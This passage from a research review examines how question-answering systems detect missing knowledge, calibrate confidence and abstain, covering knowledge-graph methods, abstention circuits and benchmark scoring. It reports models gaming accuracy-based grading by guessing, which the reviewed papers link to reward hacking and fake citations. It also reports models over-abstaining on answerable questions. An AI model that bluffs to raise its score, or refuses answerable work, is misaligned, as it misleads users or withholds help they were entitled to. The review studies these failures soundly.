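| No retrieval | Answers from memory | 46% | 2.89 |
| Simple retrieval | Puts the retrieved documents in the prompt | 63% | 2.42 |
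| REPLUG | Answers from each document separately and combines the probabilities | 62% | 3.37 |
| RAT | Retrieves repeatedly while reasoning | 56% | 2.79 |
| FiD | Encodes passages separately, then combines them | 31% | 3.61 |

Across the methods, higher accuracy usually came with smaller sets. REPLUG is the main exception, since it was about as accurate as simple retrieval but its sets were much larger. It combines the probabilities from many documents, which dilutes the influence of any one passage, including the one with the answer. Set size therefore depends partly on how a system uses its evidence, so a given size doesn't mean the same thing in two systems.

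On HealthVer, a dataset of medical claims, simple retrieval raised accuracy from 45% to 54% without reducing uncertainty. The average set of answer options grew slightly, from 2.62 to 2.65.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each search returned. This made little difference on a programming dataset where the model answered 88% of questions correctly without retrieval. On a second programming dataset and one about checking claims in conversations, most methods became less accurate and less certain. Strong memory may therefore protect a model from irrelevant documents, but other differences between the datasets could also explain the results.

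Retrieving more evidence doesn't always fix the failure that Ansari and Agrahari found, because Nguyen and colleagues report that retrieval depth can also amplify confident errors. The study's multiple-choice format limits what it can establish about missing facts, since the right answer is always among the options. None of the eight methods searches a knowledge graph.

### UaG and its error budget

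Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, extended conformal prediction to a language model that searches a knowledge graph. Their system, UaG, returns a set of answers and aims to include at least one right answer with a chosen probability. It uses three thresholds:

1. Starting from the entity in the question, UaG compares each available relation with the question and the relations it has already followed. It follows the relation if the texts are similar enough.
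2. It compares the whole path with the question. If they are similar enough, the entity at the end of the path becomes a candidate answer.
3. Llama 3 8B reads the paths and writes an answer. UaG keeps the candidates that are similar enough to this answer.

The system can lose the right answer at any of these three steps. If each step loses it for 10% of questions, the whole system could fail on up to 30%, or on 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% if the losses are independent. Limiting each step to a third of the total allowed error would keep the system within that total, but could make the final sets larger than necessary.

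UaG instead treats the three error rates as settings to choose together. It runs the whole pipeline on questions with known answers, using many combinations of the three rates, and counts how often the final set contains no right answer. A method called Learn Then Test then asks whether each count is low enough to rule out a failure rate above the limit. If k of n questions fail and the limit is α, the test computes

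p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

The p-value, p, is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly α. Suppose n is 100 and α is 20%. A combination with 13 failures has a p of 0.047 and passes at the 5% level, while one with 14 failures has a p of 0.080 and does not pass. UaG chooses the passing combination with the smallest average set size.

Testing many combinations creates a further problem, because some will pass by luck. Ni and colleagues' settings give about 90 combinations. If every one had a true failure rate exactly at the limit, four or five would pass at the 5% level on average. Learn Then Test requires a correction, such as dividing 5% by the number of tests. Ni and colleagues found the correction too conservative and used a heuristic without it, so their theorem does not cover the system they ran.

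They also fine-tuned the model that compares texts on the benchmarks' training data, and calibrated the thresholds on the training data. Any overlap would make the calibration questions look easier than new ones. Despite both problems, the measured failure rates stayed within the limits:

| Benchmark | Failure limit | Sets with a right answer | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 10% | 92.3% | 68.6 |
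| WebQSP | 15% | 87.2% | 39.1 |
| WebQSP | 20% | 83.1% | 17.9 |
| CWQ | 20% | 81.4% | 140 |
| CWQ | 40% | 61.0% | 30.1 |

Few people would find a list of 69 answers useful, even though it is much shorter than the average WebQSP graph of 1,374 entities. Earlier conformal methods considered only the text a language model generated, and they couldn't meet any limit below 35% because that text too often lacked the right answer. Ni and colleagues report that UaG's sets are 40% smaller on average than those of the methods they compared it with, but this comparison is possible only at the looser limits, where the other methods also work.

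The guarantee concerns whether the set contains at least one right answer, even when a question has several. For a question about which religions people practise in Indonesia, UaG returned all four recorded answers, along with "The Religion of Java", which is a book, and "The Language of the Gods", another name for Sanskrit. A set containing only Islam would also have counted as a success.

UaG ran on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. With each answer set reduced to one answer, it was 66.8% accurate on WebQSP, compared with 85.7% for RoG, which was trained on such questions.

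### Separate scores for evidence and answers

A set of 18 candidates doesn't show whether the evidence was weak or the language model used it badly. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) score the two separately in *Double-Calibration*. Their system, DoublyCal, first scores a path in the graph, then gives the path and its score to a language model, which states its confidence in each answer.

Their example is a question about the name of Snoopy's brother. The path "sibling of Snoopy" leads to Spike and Belle, and only Spike is right. If a path leads to n candidates and s of them are right, its score is

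(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

This gives (1 + 0.5) / (2 + 1) = 0.5. Adding the condition that the sibling is male leaves only Spike, so the score rises to (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 1) = 0.75. The added constants keep the score of a path with very few candidates away from 0 and 1, where the simple fraction would often put it.

The formula requires the correct answers, which a working system doesn't have. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a smaller language model, Llama 2 7B, to write a useful path for a question and predict the path's score. They first trained it to imitate examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward weighted 85% on the quality of the path and 15% on the accuracy of the score. For a new question, it supplies up to three paths. The main language model, usually GPT-3.5, reads them and gives its answers with a confidence score for each.

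The table compares DoublyCal with RoG and SubgraphRAG, another graph system, using the same simple request for a confidence score. F1 is out of 100.

| System | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, ECE | CWQ, F1 | CWQ, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a graph | 44.6 | 0.277 | 29.5 | 0.388 |
| RoG | 67.1 | 0.196 | 43.0 | 0.274 |
| SubgraphRAG | 77.3 | 0.111 | 52.2 | 0.399 |
| DoublyCal | 76.7 | 0.045 | 50.1 | 0.179 |

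DoublyCal was much better calibrated, but its answers were no more accurate than SubgraphRAG's in this comparison. On the more complex CWQ questions, its confidence was still off by 18 percentage points on average.

The best evidence for the method comes from a test that removed the path scores from the prompt. On WebQSP, F1 hardly changed, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.206. On three-step questions from MetaQA, a benchmark about films, the error rose from 0.059 to 0.572. The language model must therefore have used the scores when it stated its confidence.

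GPT-3.5 didn't simply copy the scores DoublyCal gave to knowledge-graph paths. For a question about where Martin Luther King Jr. grew up, DoublyCal found one path to his birthplace, Atlanta, and another to the place of his death, Memphis, and scored both at 0.8. GPT-3.5 gave Atlanta a confidence of 0.8 and Memphis only 0.1. Using the path scores alone as the final confidence gave an error of 0.213 on WebQSP, about as bad as leaving them out. Smoothing may be one reason, since it gives a path that leads only to the right answer a target score of 0.75 instead of 1.

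Rich's 2025 MIT thesis, *Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Graph Retrieval Methods and Their Use in LLM Question-Answering*, provides contrary evidence. Rich trained a retriever to estimate its uncertainty about each triple's relevance, then showed these estimates to language models, which in most cases could not reason effectively over them. Uncertainty along a path still correlated with whether the answer was right, so a separate program might use the scores better than the language model does. DoublyCal's scores may be easier to use because they concern whole paths and come from training on which paths led to right answers.

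Putting scores in a prompt can also lower accuracy. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a model received its own earlier confidence scores with the highest one swapped for a lower one. Accuracy fell for most retrieval methods, although the documents and the options had not changed. A badly wrong path score could mislead a language model in the same way.

Lu and colleagues compare DoublyCal with several ways of asking for a confidence score, but not with a system that rescales the stated confidence using held-out questions. Such rescaling, for example Platt scaling, could remove much of the average overconfidence without any path scores. The system that always reports 0.785 also has low calibration error, even though its score gives no useful information about individual answers. The main comparisons don't include selective risk, so they don't show whether DoublyCal's scores would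 be better for deciding which questions to abstain on.

Incomplete benchmark labels can also make a correct answer look overconfident. George W. Bush was born in New Haven and spent much of his childhood in Midland, Texas, but the benchmark lists only New Haven as the place he lived as a child. SubgraphRAG answered Midland with a confidence of 1.0, which Lu and colleagues present as an overconfident error. DoublyCal answered Connecticut with a confidence of 0.3, and its score looks better calibrated here only because the benchmark omits Midland.

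Training took about 11.5 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, and generating the paths takes about one second per question. Because the paths are short, DoublyCal's prompts were about 39% as long as SubgraphRAG's. Lu and colleagues caution that the path scores may become less informative if the graph is extremely sparse, which is when detecting missing evidence matters most.

### Checking answers against the retrieved subgraph

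A separate detector can also check the answer after the language model has chosen it. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained one that uses the part of the graph the system retrieved. If the question is about the capital of Australia and the model chooses Canberra, the detector uses the connections from Canberra to Australia and to other nearby entities.

KG-Guard represents each entity and relation by a numerical summary of its name. It marks the entities in the question and the proposed answers, and adds a node for the question. A graph neural network then processes the resulting graph, and a small classifier estimates the chance that each proposed answer is wrong. KG-Guard needs no access to the language model's activations or probabilities.

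In the main tests, Llama 4 Scout answered questions from WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a Polish benchmark that uses Wikidata. Sawczyn and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if the benchmark didn't list it as correct. The table shows F1 scores for detecting hallucinated answers.

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa, reading the triples as text | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
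| Comparison with ten new answers | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with full context | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Flagging every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

Two of KG-Guard's three results look much less impressive when compared with the last row. About 72% of the proposed answers on CWQ and PUGG were wrong, so flagging every answer catches all the wrong ones with a precision of 0.72. This gives an F1 of 2 × 0.72 / 1.72, or about 0.84. KG-Guard beats this baseline by 3.9 points on CWQ and 0.8 on PUGG.

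KG-Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.91 on WebQSP, 0.94 on CWQ and 0.90 on PUGG, while an uninformative detector would score 0.49, 0.72 and 0.72. Its probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.023 and 0.084.

Removing the graph and giving the detector only the question lowered its F1 by 11.4 points on WebQSP, 4.6 on CWQ and 2.0 on PUGG. The graph therefore adds information about errors, but on PUGG the detector's F1 was nearly as high with the question alone.

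KG-Guard must be retrained for each combination of language model, retriever and answering method, since different systems make different errors. When answers came from another answering method, G-Retriever, GPT-5-mini had a higher F1 than KG-Guard on all three benchmarks. But KG-Guard is much cheaper to run. It has about 358 million parameters, of which only 2.5 million need training, and it makes no calls to a language model.

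Sawczyn and colleagues also told Llama 4 Scout which of its answers KG-Guard had flagged and asked it to try again, up to five times. The F1 of the answers rose from 59.5 to 72.5 on WebQSP, from 57.2 to 71.7 on CWQ and from 53.1 to 67.2 on PUGG, with most of the gain in the first round. These gains are measured against the model's first answers, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts rather than the flags.

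The model searches the same subgraph on every attempt, so it cannot find an answer that the retriever missed. KG-Guard also cannot evaluate an abstention, because an abstention has no node in the graph. It estimates how likely a proposed answer is to be wrong, but a high estimate doesn't show whether the right answer is missing from the graph, in the graph but not retrieved, or retrieved but not proposed.

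### Graphs built from the model's own answer

Some detectors described as knowledge-graph methods use no external graph. They convert a language model's answer into triples and check whether the model would affirm each one.

In *Lie to Me*, Kale and Alfeo (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash split a sentence into triples, rate their confidence in each triple, and average the ratings. They compared this with a single rating for the whole sentence. On 501 sentences from biographies, about half of them false, splitting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting false sentences from 79% to 85% and Gemini's from 78% to 84%. On short factual questions from SimpleQA, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy rose from 57% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 56% for Gemini. These are best-case figures because they chose the threshold that maximized accuracy on the same data.

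Averaging the confidence scores of a sentence's triples can hide an error. If a model gives four true triples a confidence of 0.9 each and a false one 0.2, the sentence scores 0.76. Using the lowest score instead would expose the false triple, but it would also make long sentences more likely to score low because of one mistaken rating.

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, use repetition instead of stated confidence. The model answers the same request several times, and the simplest version of the method scores a triple f as

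score(f) = 1 − (answers containing f) / (all new answers)

If the triple (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure) appears in 18 of 20 new answers, its score is 0.1. A triple that appears in only 2 of the 20 has a score of 0.9 and is more likely to be invented. Two other versions use a language model to judge whether each new answer supports the triple, so an answer can count as support even if it uses different wording.

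FactSelfCheck performed about as well on whole sentences as earlier methods that compare repeated answers, but it was more useful for correction because a triple identifies the part of the sentence that needs to change. Telling a language model which triples were suspect increased the factual content of its corrected text by 35.5% over a baseline, compared with 10.6% when it was told which sentences were suspect.

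Neither method adds evidence from outside the language model. Rewriting "Marie Curie discovered uranium" as the triple (Marie Curie, discovered, uranium) only changes the format of the model's claim. If the model repeats this mistake in every new answer, FactSelfCheck gives the triple a score of 0, the lowest possible suspicion. KG-Guard's triples existed before the model answered, so they can conflict with what it wrote. To get the same benefit, a system that extracts triples from an answer would have to check them against another source, as QuCo-RAG does when it looks up the names in a corpus.

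## Whether detecting unfamiliar facts reduces confident errors

A detector only produces a score, and a system has to act on it. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the system can abstain or retrieve more evidence and try again. The number of remaining errors depends on the detector, the threshold and the action.

### One detector and three actions

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A detector flags 200 of the answers, of which 120 are wrong and 80 are right.

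If the system abstains on the flagged questions, it gives 800 answers, of which 180 are wrong, and its selective risk falls from 30% to 22.5%. It also loses 80 right answers. Abstaining on 200 random questions would remove about 60 errors and leave about 240 in the 800 answers, so the risk would stay at about 30%.

The system could instead search for evidence and answer the flagged questions again. Suppose this corrects 60 of the wrong answers but makes 10 of the right ones wrong. The system then makes 300 − 60 + 10 = 250 errors in 1,000 answers, a risk of 25%. This leaves more errors than abstaining does, but it also gives 130 more right answers.

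Whether it is better to answer or abstain depends on how much harm an error does. In the table below, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points.

| Action on flagged questions | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer anyway | 700 | 300 | 700 | 400 | −200 |
| Abstain | 620 | 180 | 620 | 440 | 80 |
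| Retrieve and try again | 750 | 250 | 750 | 500 | 0 |

Retrieval scores highest until L reaches 130/70, or about 1.9, and abstention scores highest above that. A system can also combine the two by searching first and abstaining only if the new evidence doesn't support an answer.

The example doesn't show that the detector reduces confident errors, because the system may already have had low confidence in most of the 120 wrong answers. If the system could have removed 110 errors by abstaining on its 200 least confident answers, the detector prevents only 10 more at the same answer rate.

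### Why models answer unanswerable questions

A language model can contain a good signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026).

They looked at the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token, just before it starts to answer. Some tokens begin an abstention, such as "Unsure" or "I don't know", and the researchers treated all the others as beginning an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

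Δ(x) = (highest logit among answer tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens)

A positive margin means the leading answer token is more probable than the leading abstention token. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the answer token about e^3.25, or 26, times as probable. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

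The questions came from three benchmarks. KUQ has open questions with no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0 has questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and MuSiQue has multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Across the 30 model-benchmark combinations, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). Yet the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

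These results are compatible because AUROC measures only how well the margin ranks the questions. The models act on whether the margin is above zero, and zero may not be a good threshold.

The margin is roughly the sum of contributions from the attention heads and from the MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. To find which of these components were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They classified a component as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

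The two groups together made up 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components. The components that promote commitment tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model builds up a preference to answer, and that the later push towards abstaining is often too weak to reverse it.

Removing the components labelled commitment-promoting made the models answer more often, although the label implies that they should have abstained more. Changes from abstaining to answering outnumbered the reverse, 31.7% to 3.4%. The margin's AUROC also fell by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. The commitment-promoting components therefore seem to help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, as well as making it more likely to answer.

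Strengthening either group up to threefold mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other:

| Version | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.0% | 29.6% | 69.2% |
| Stronger commitment components | 21.0% | 41.8% | 68.6% |
| Stronger abstention components | 41.5% | 19.7% | 69.4% |
| Trained policy | 12.7% | 24.5% | 81.4% |

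The totals for the two strengthened versions and the policy's 24.5% were calculated by assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which fits the original model's figures. Under that assumption, strengthening a group of components left the share of right decisions almost unchanged, so it had the effect of moving a threshold.

The trained policy in the last row is a small neural network that takes the contributions of 16 to 64 of these components as input and estimates the chance that the question is answerable. The system abstains if that chance falls below a threshold set on separate questions. The policy's decisions were right 12.2 points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin, and it cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin on the same test questions, so the improvement doesn't come only from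 a better threshold.

Most of the gain comes from answering more of the answerable questions. By the calculation above, false abstentions fell by about 19 points, while answers to unanswerable questions fell by about 5. The study also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. The policy's decision to let a model answer an answerable question counts as right even if the model's answer is wrong.

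A similar gap appears in what models write. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on concepts that don't exist. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept means, but wrongly said yes only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 had the lowest overall rates of invention, at 7.3% and 9.1%. However, models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of the difference between models comes from general caution.

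### Grading and the incentive to guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why models don't act on their uncertainty. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

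The argument appeared first in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint that reviewed influential benchmarks and leaderboards. It found that only one evaluation, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. As a result, a model can rank higher than another despite making more errors. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained.

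Rare facts can lead to errors as early as pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used to judge whether a statement is valid, so generating valid statements can't be much easier than judging them. A model can't tell a person's birthday from the other 364 dates unless it has seen that birthday. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these, but accuracy-based grading discourages abstaining.

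Their remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs L, answering with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. With L = 0, as in ordinary accuracy, any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The next table gives the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The rate of wrong answers is the model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

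| Model | Right, without and with safeguard | Wrong, without and with | Answer rate, without and with | Selective risk, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 99%, 70% | 28%, 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 93%, 56% | 47%, 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 96%, 51% | 49%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 67%, 54% | 45%, 37% |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than right ones, and it lowered selective risk, which random abstention would not do. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

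When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised all four scores. It also raised them slightly when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, which Kalai and colleagues take as a sign that stating the rule removes the conflict with accuracy. But this small gain in accuracy came from a different procedure, because they had changed the safeguard in that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

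Stating the rule also changed behaviour without the safeguard. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told that abstaining would earn no credit, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer. But the models adjusted too little at high stakes. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

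*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation, arguing that a model can't prefer guessing to abstaining because it only computes the next token. On this view, rewards affect the style of the text, but the model always generates something.

A model always generates something, and that can include "I don't know." The commit-abstain margin directly compares continuations that answer with those that abstain, and the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the stated penalty rose. Incentives can therefore change how often a model abstains, even if it has no separate faculty of choice. It is harder to say how much of today's error rate incentives explain, since a model may also guess because it can't tell that it lacks the fact.

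*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate these causes by comparing obscure questions that have a real answer with questions that have none. The model is about equally unable to produce a true answer in both cases, but the honest response is different.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy is limited in practice because people rarely attach a penalty or a confidence threshold to their questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for a general audience, adds that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. This is correct, but a model could avoid all hallucinations by abstaining on everything, so whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how many right answers are lost.

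### Frontier models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, penalises errors in its main score. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. A separate hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + abstained)

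This rate is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model with 90 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%, although 10% of its answers are wrong. A model with 10 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 81 abstentions has a rate of 10%, although 47% of its answers are wrong. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

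In November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. Its accuracy is 79%, so about 12% of its responses are wrong and the other 9% are abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, but only about 13% of its full answers are wrong.

Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, which implies that 24% of its answers were wrong and the same 9% were neither right nor wrong. The two models were tested on different sets of questions because Artificial Analysis has since removed those that had become too easy, but that change lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 apparently halved its errors by getting more questions right, without abstaining more often.

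Other models changed mainly in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate instead rose by 14 points from Opus 4.8, to 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain, though its net score rose by 7 points. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 also abstains less than Mythos 5, giving more right and more wrong answers, and that its net score is slightly lower.

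Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate among large models, at 4%. If a model with that rate got half the questions right, only 2% of its responses would be wrong.

A model that is willing to abstain may still abstain on the wrong questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight frontier models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong answer in its place.

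| Models | Abstention rate when the right answer was available |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.2% and 0.0% |
| Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of the models. If a model could always recognise the right answer, its abstention rate should have risen from 0% to 100%. Some of the abstentions when the right answer was present were probably reasonable, because the model may not have known it. But the small increase suggests that the models' general tendency to abstain mattered far more than whether the right answer was available.

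These results don't show what happens when a model can search. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100% even with search, because some questions have no answer. In the commit-abstain study, every model favored answering over abstaining on some unanswerable questions in both benchmarks that supply documents, but those models are small. A comparison of one frontier model with and without search would need to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

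The counts also depend on the grader. AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, uses one language model to judge whether a response is an abstention and another to judge whether an answer to a solvable question is correct. The prompts reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) give the abstention judge the label for whether the model should have abstained, which could bias its verdict. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a failed exact match doesn't prove that the model hallucinated, because the reference list may lack a valid form of the answer.

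### Which studies measured fewer errors

Only two studies, one on role-support counts and one on sufficient context, compared the errors left by their method with those left by an existing confidence score at the same answer rate. The benefits were modest or uneven.

| Method | What the researchers measured | Errors at a fixed answer rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Role-support counts (Lee) | Selective risk with and without the counts | Yes, but only in knowledge graphs |
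| Sufficient-context label (Joren and colleagues) | Accuracy of the answers given, against confidence alone | Yes |
| Familiarity probe (Brzezinka) | Selective risk averaged over all answer rates | Only as an average |
| QuCo-RAG (Min and colleagues) | Exact match after extra searches | No, accuracy only |
| KG-Guard (Sawczyn and colleagues) | Detection of wrong answers, then F1 after new attempts | No |
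| Perplexity (Ansari and Agrahari) | Detection of unsupported answers | No |
| Commit-abstain policy (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues) | Whether the model abstained on unanswerable questions | No |
| Two-answer safeguard (Kalai and colleagues) | Right answers and penalised scores | No, the answer rate fell |

Accuracy shows how often a system gives wrong answers only if it answers every question. In that case, QuCo-RAG's higher exact match means fewer wrong answers, though better search queries may account for some of the gain. If a system abstains, its accuracy over all questions can fall while the answers it does give become more reliable, as with the two-answer safeguard.

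The safeguard's lower selective risk shows that abstaining when answers disagree works better than abstaining at random. It could still work worse than using a score that takes less compute, such as the probability of the first answer. Testing this would require setting a threshold on that score so that Gemini 3 Pro, for example, again answered 70% of the questions, then checking whether more or less than 13% of its answers were wrong. For Lee's disputed 43% reduction, there was not even a consistent relationship between accuracy and the answer rate.

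### Thresholds when questions or retrieval change

A threshold that works well on one set of questions can work badly on another, even if the detector hasn't changed. In the opening example, the detector flagged 40% of the wrong answers and 11.4% of the right ones. If better retrieval lowered the system's errors from 300 to 100 in 1,000 and those percentages stayed the same, the detector would flag 40 wrong answers and about 103 right ones.

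Abstaining on these leaves 60 errors in 857 answers, so the selective risk still falls, from 10% to 7%. But the system now gives up 103 right answers to prevent 40 errors, when it used to give up 80 to prevent 120. Abstention was worthwhile before if an error did at least two thirds as much harm as a right answer did good, but now the harm has to be at least about 2.6 times the good.

The percentages also change in practice. Adjusting the threshold would not fix the reversal that Ansari and Agrahari found with a single retrieved passage, because the system would have to start treating high perplexity as a sign of reliability. Lee's thresholds on WN18RR failed by less, missing the intended answer rate by at most 1.3 points.

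Nguyen and colleagues applied their trained policy to two benchmarks it hadn't seen, HotpotQA and SelfAware. The policy made better decisions than the model's own margin in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, which is good evidence that the components carry a general signal. The average gain was smaller, though, at 6.9 points compared with 12.2 on the training benchmarks.

Changing the language model can change the answer rate more than any of this. In the Arctic test, replacing ChatGPT 5.6 Sol with ChatGPT Astra would have raised the abstention rate from 0.2% to 63% on the same questions. Even a small change in training may shift the rate, since *AbstentionOPSD* reports that a single example can change when a reasoning model abstains. A system that relies on a threshold therefore needs new labeled questions whenever its model, retriever or source changes, along with a new check of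 both its answer rate and the errors among its answers.
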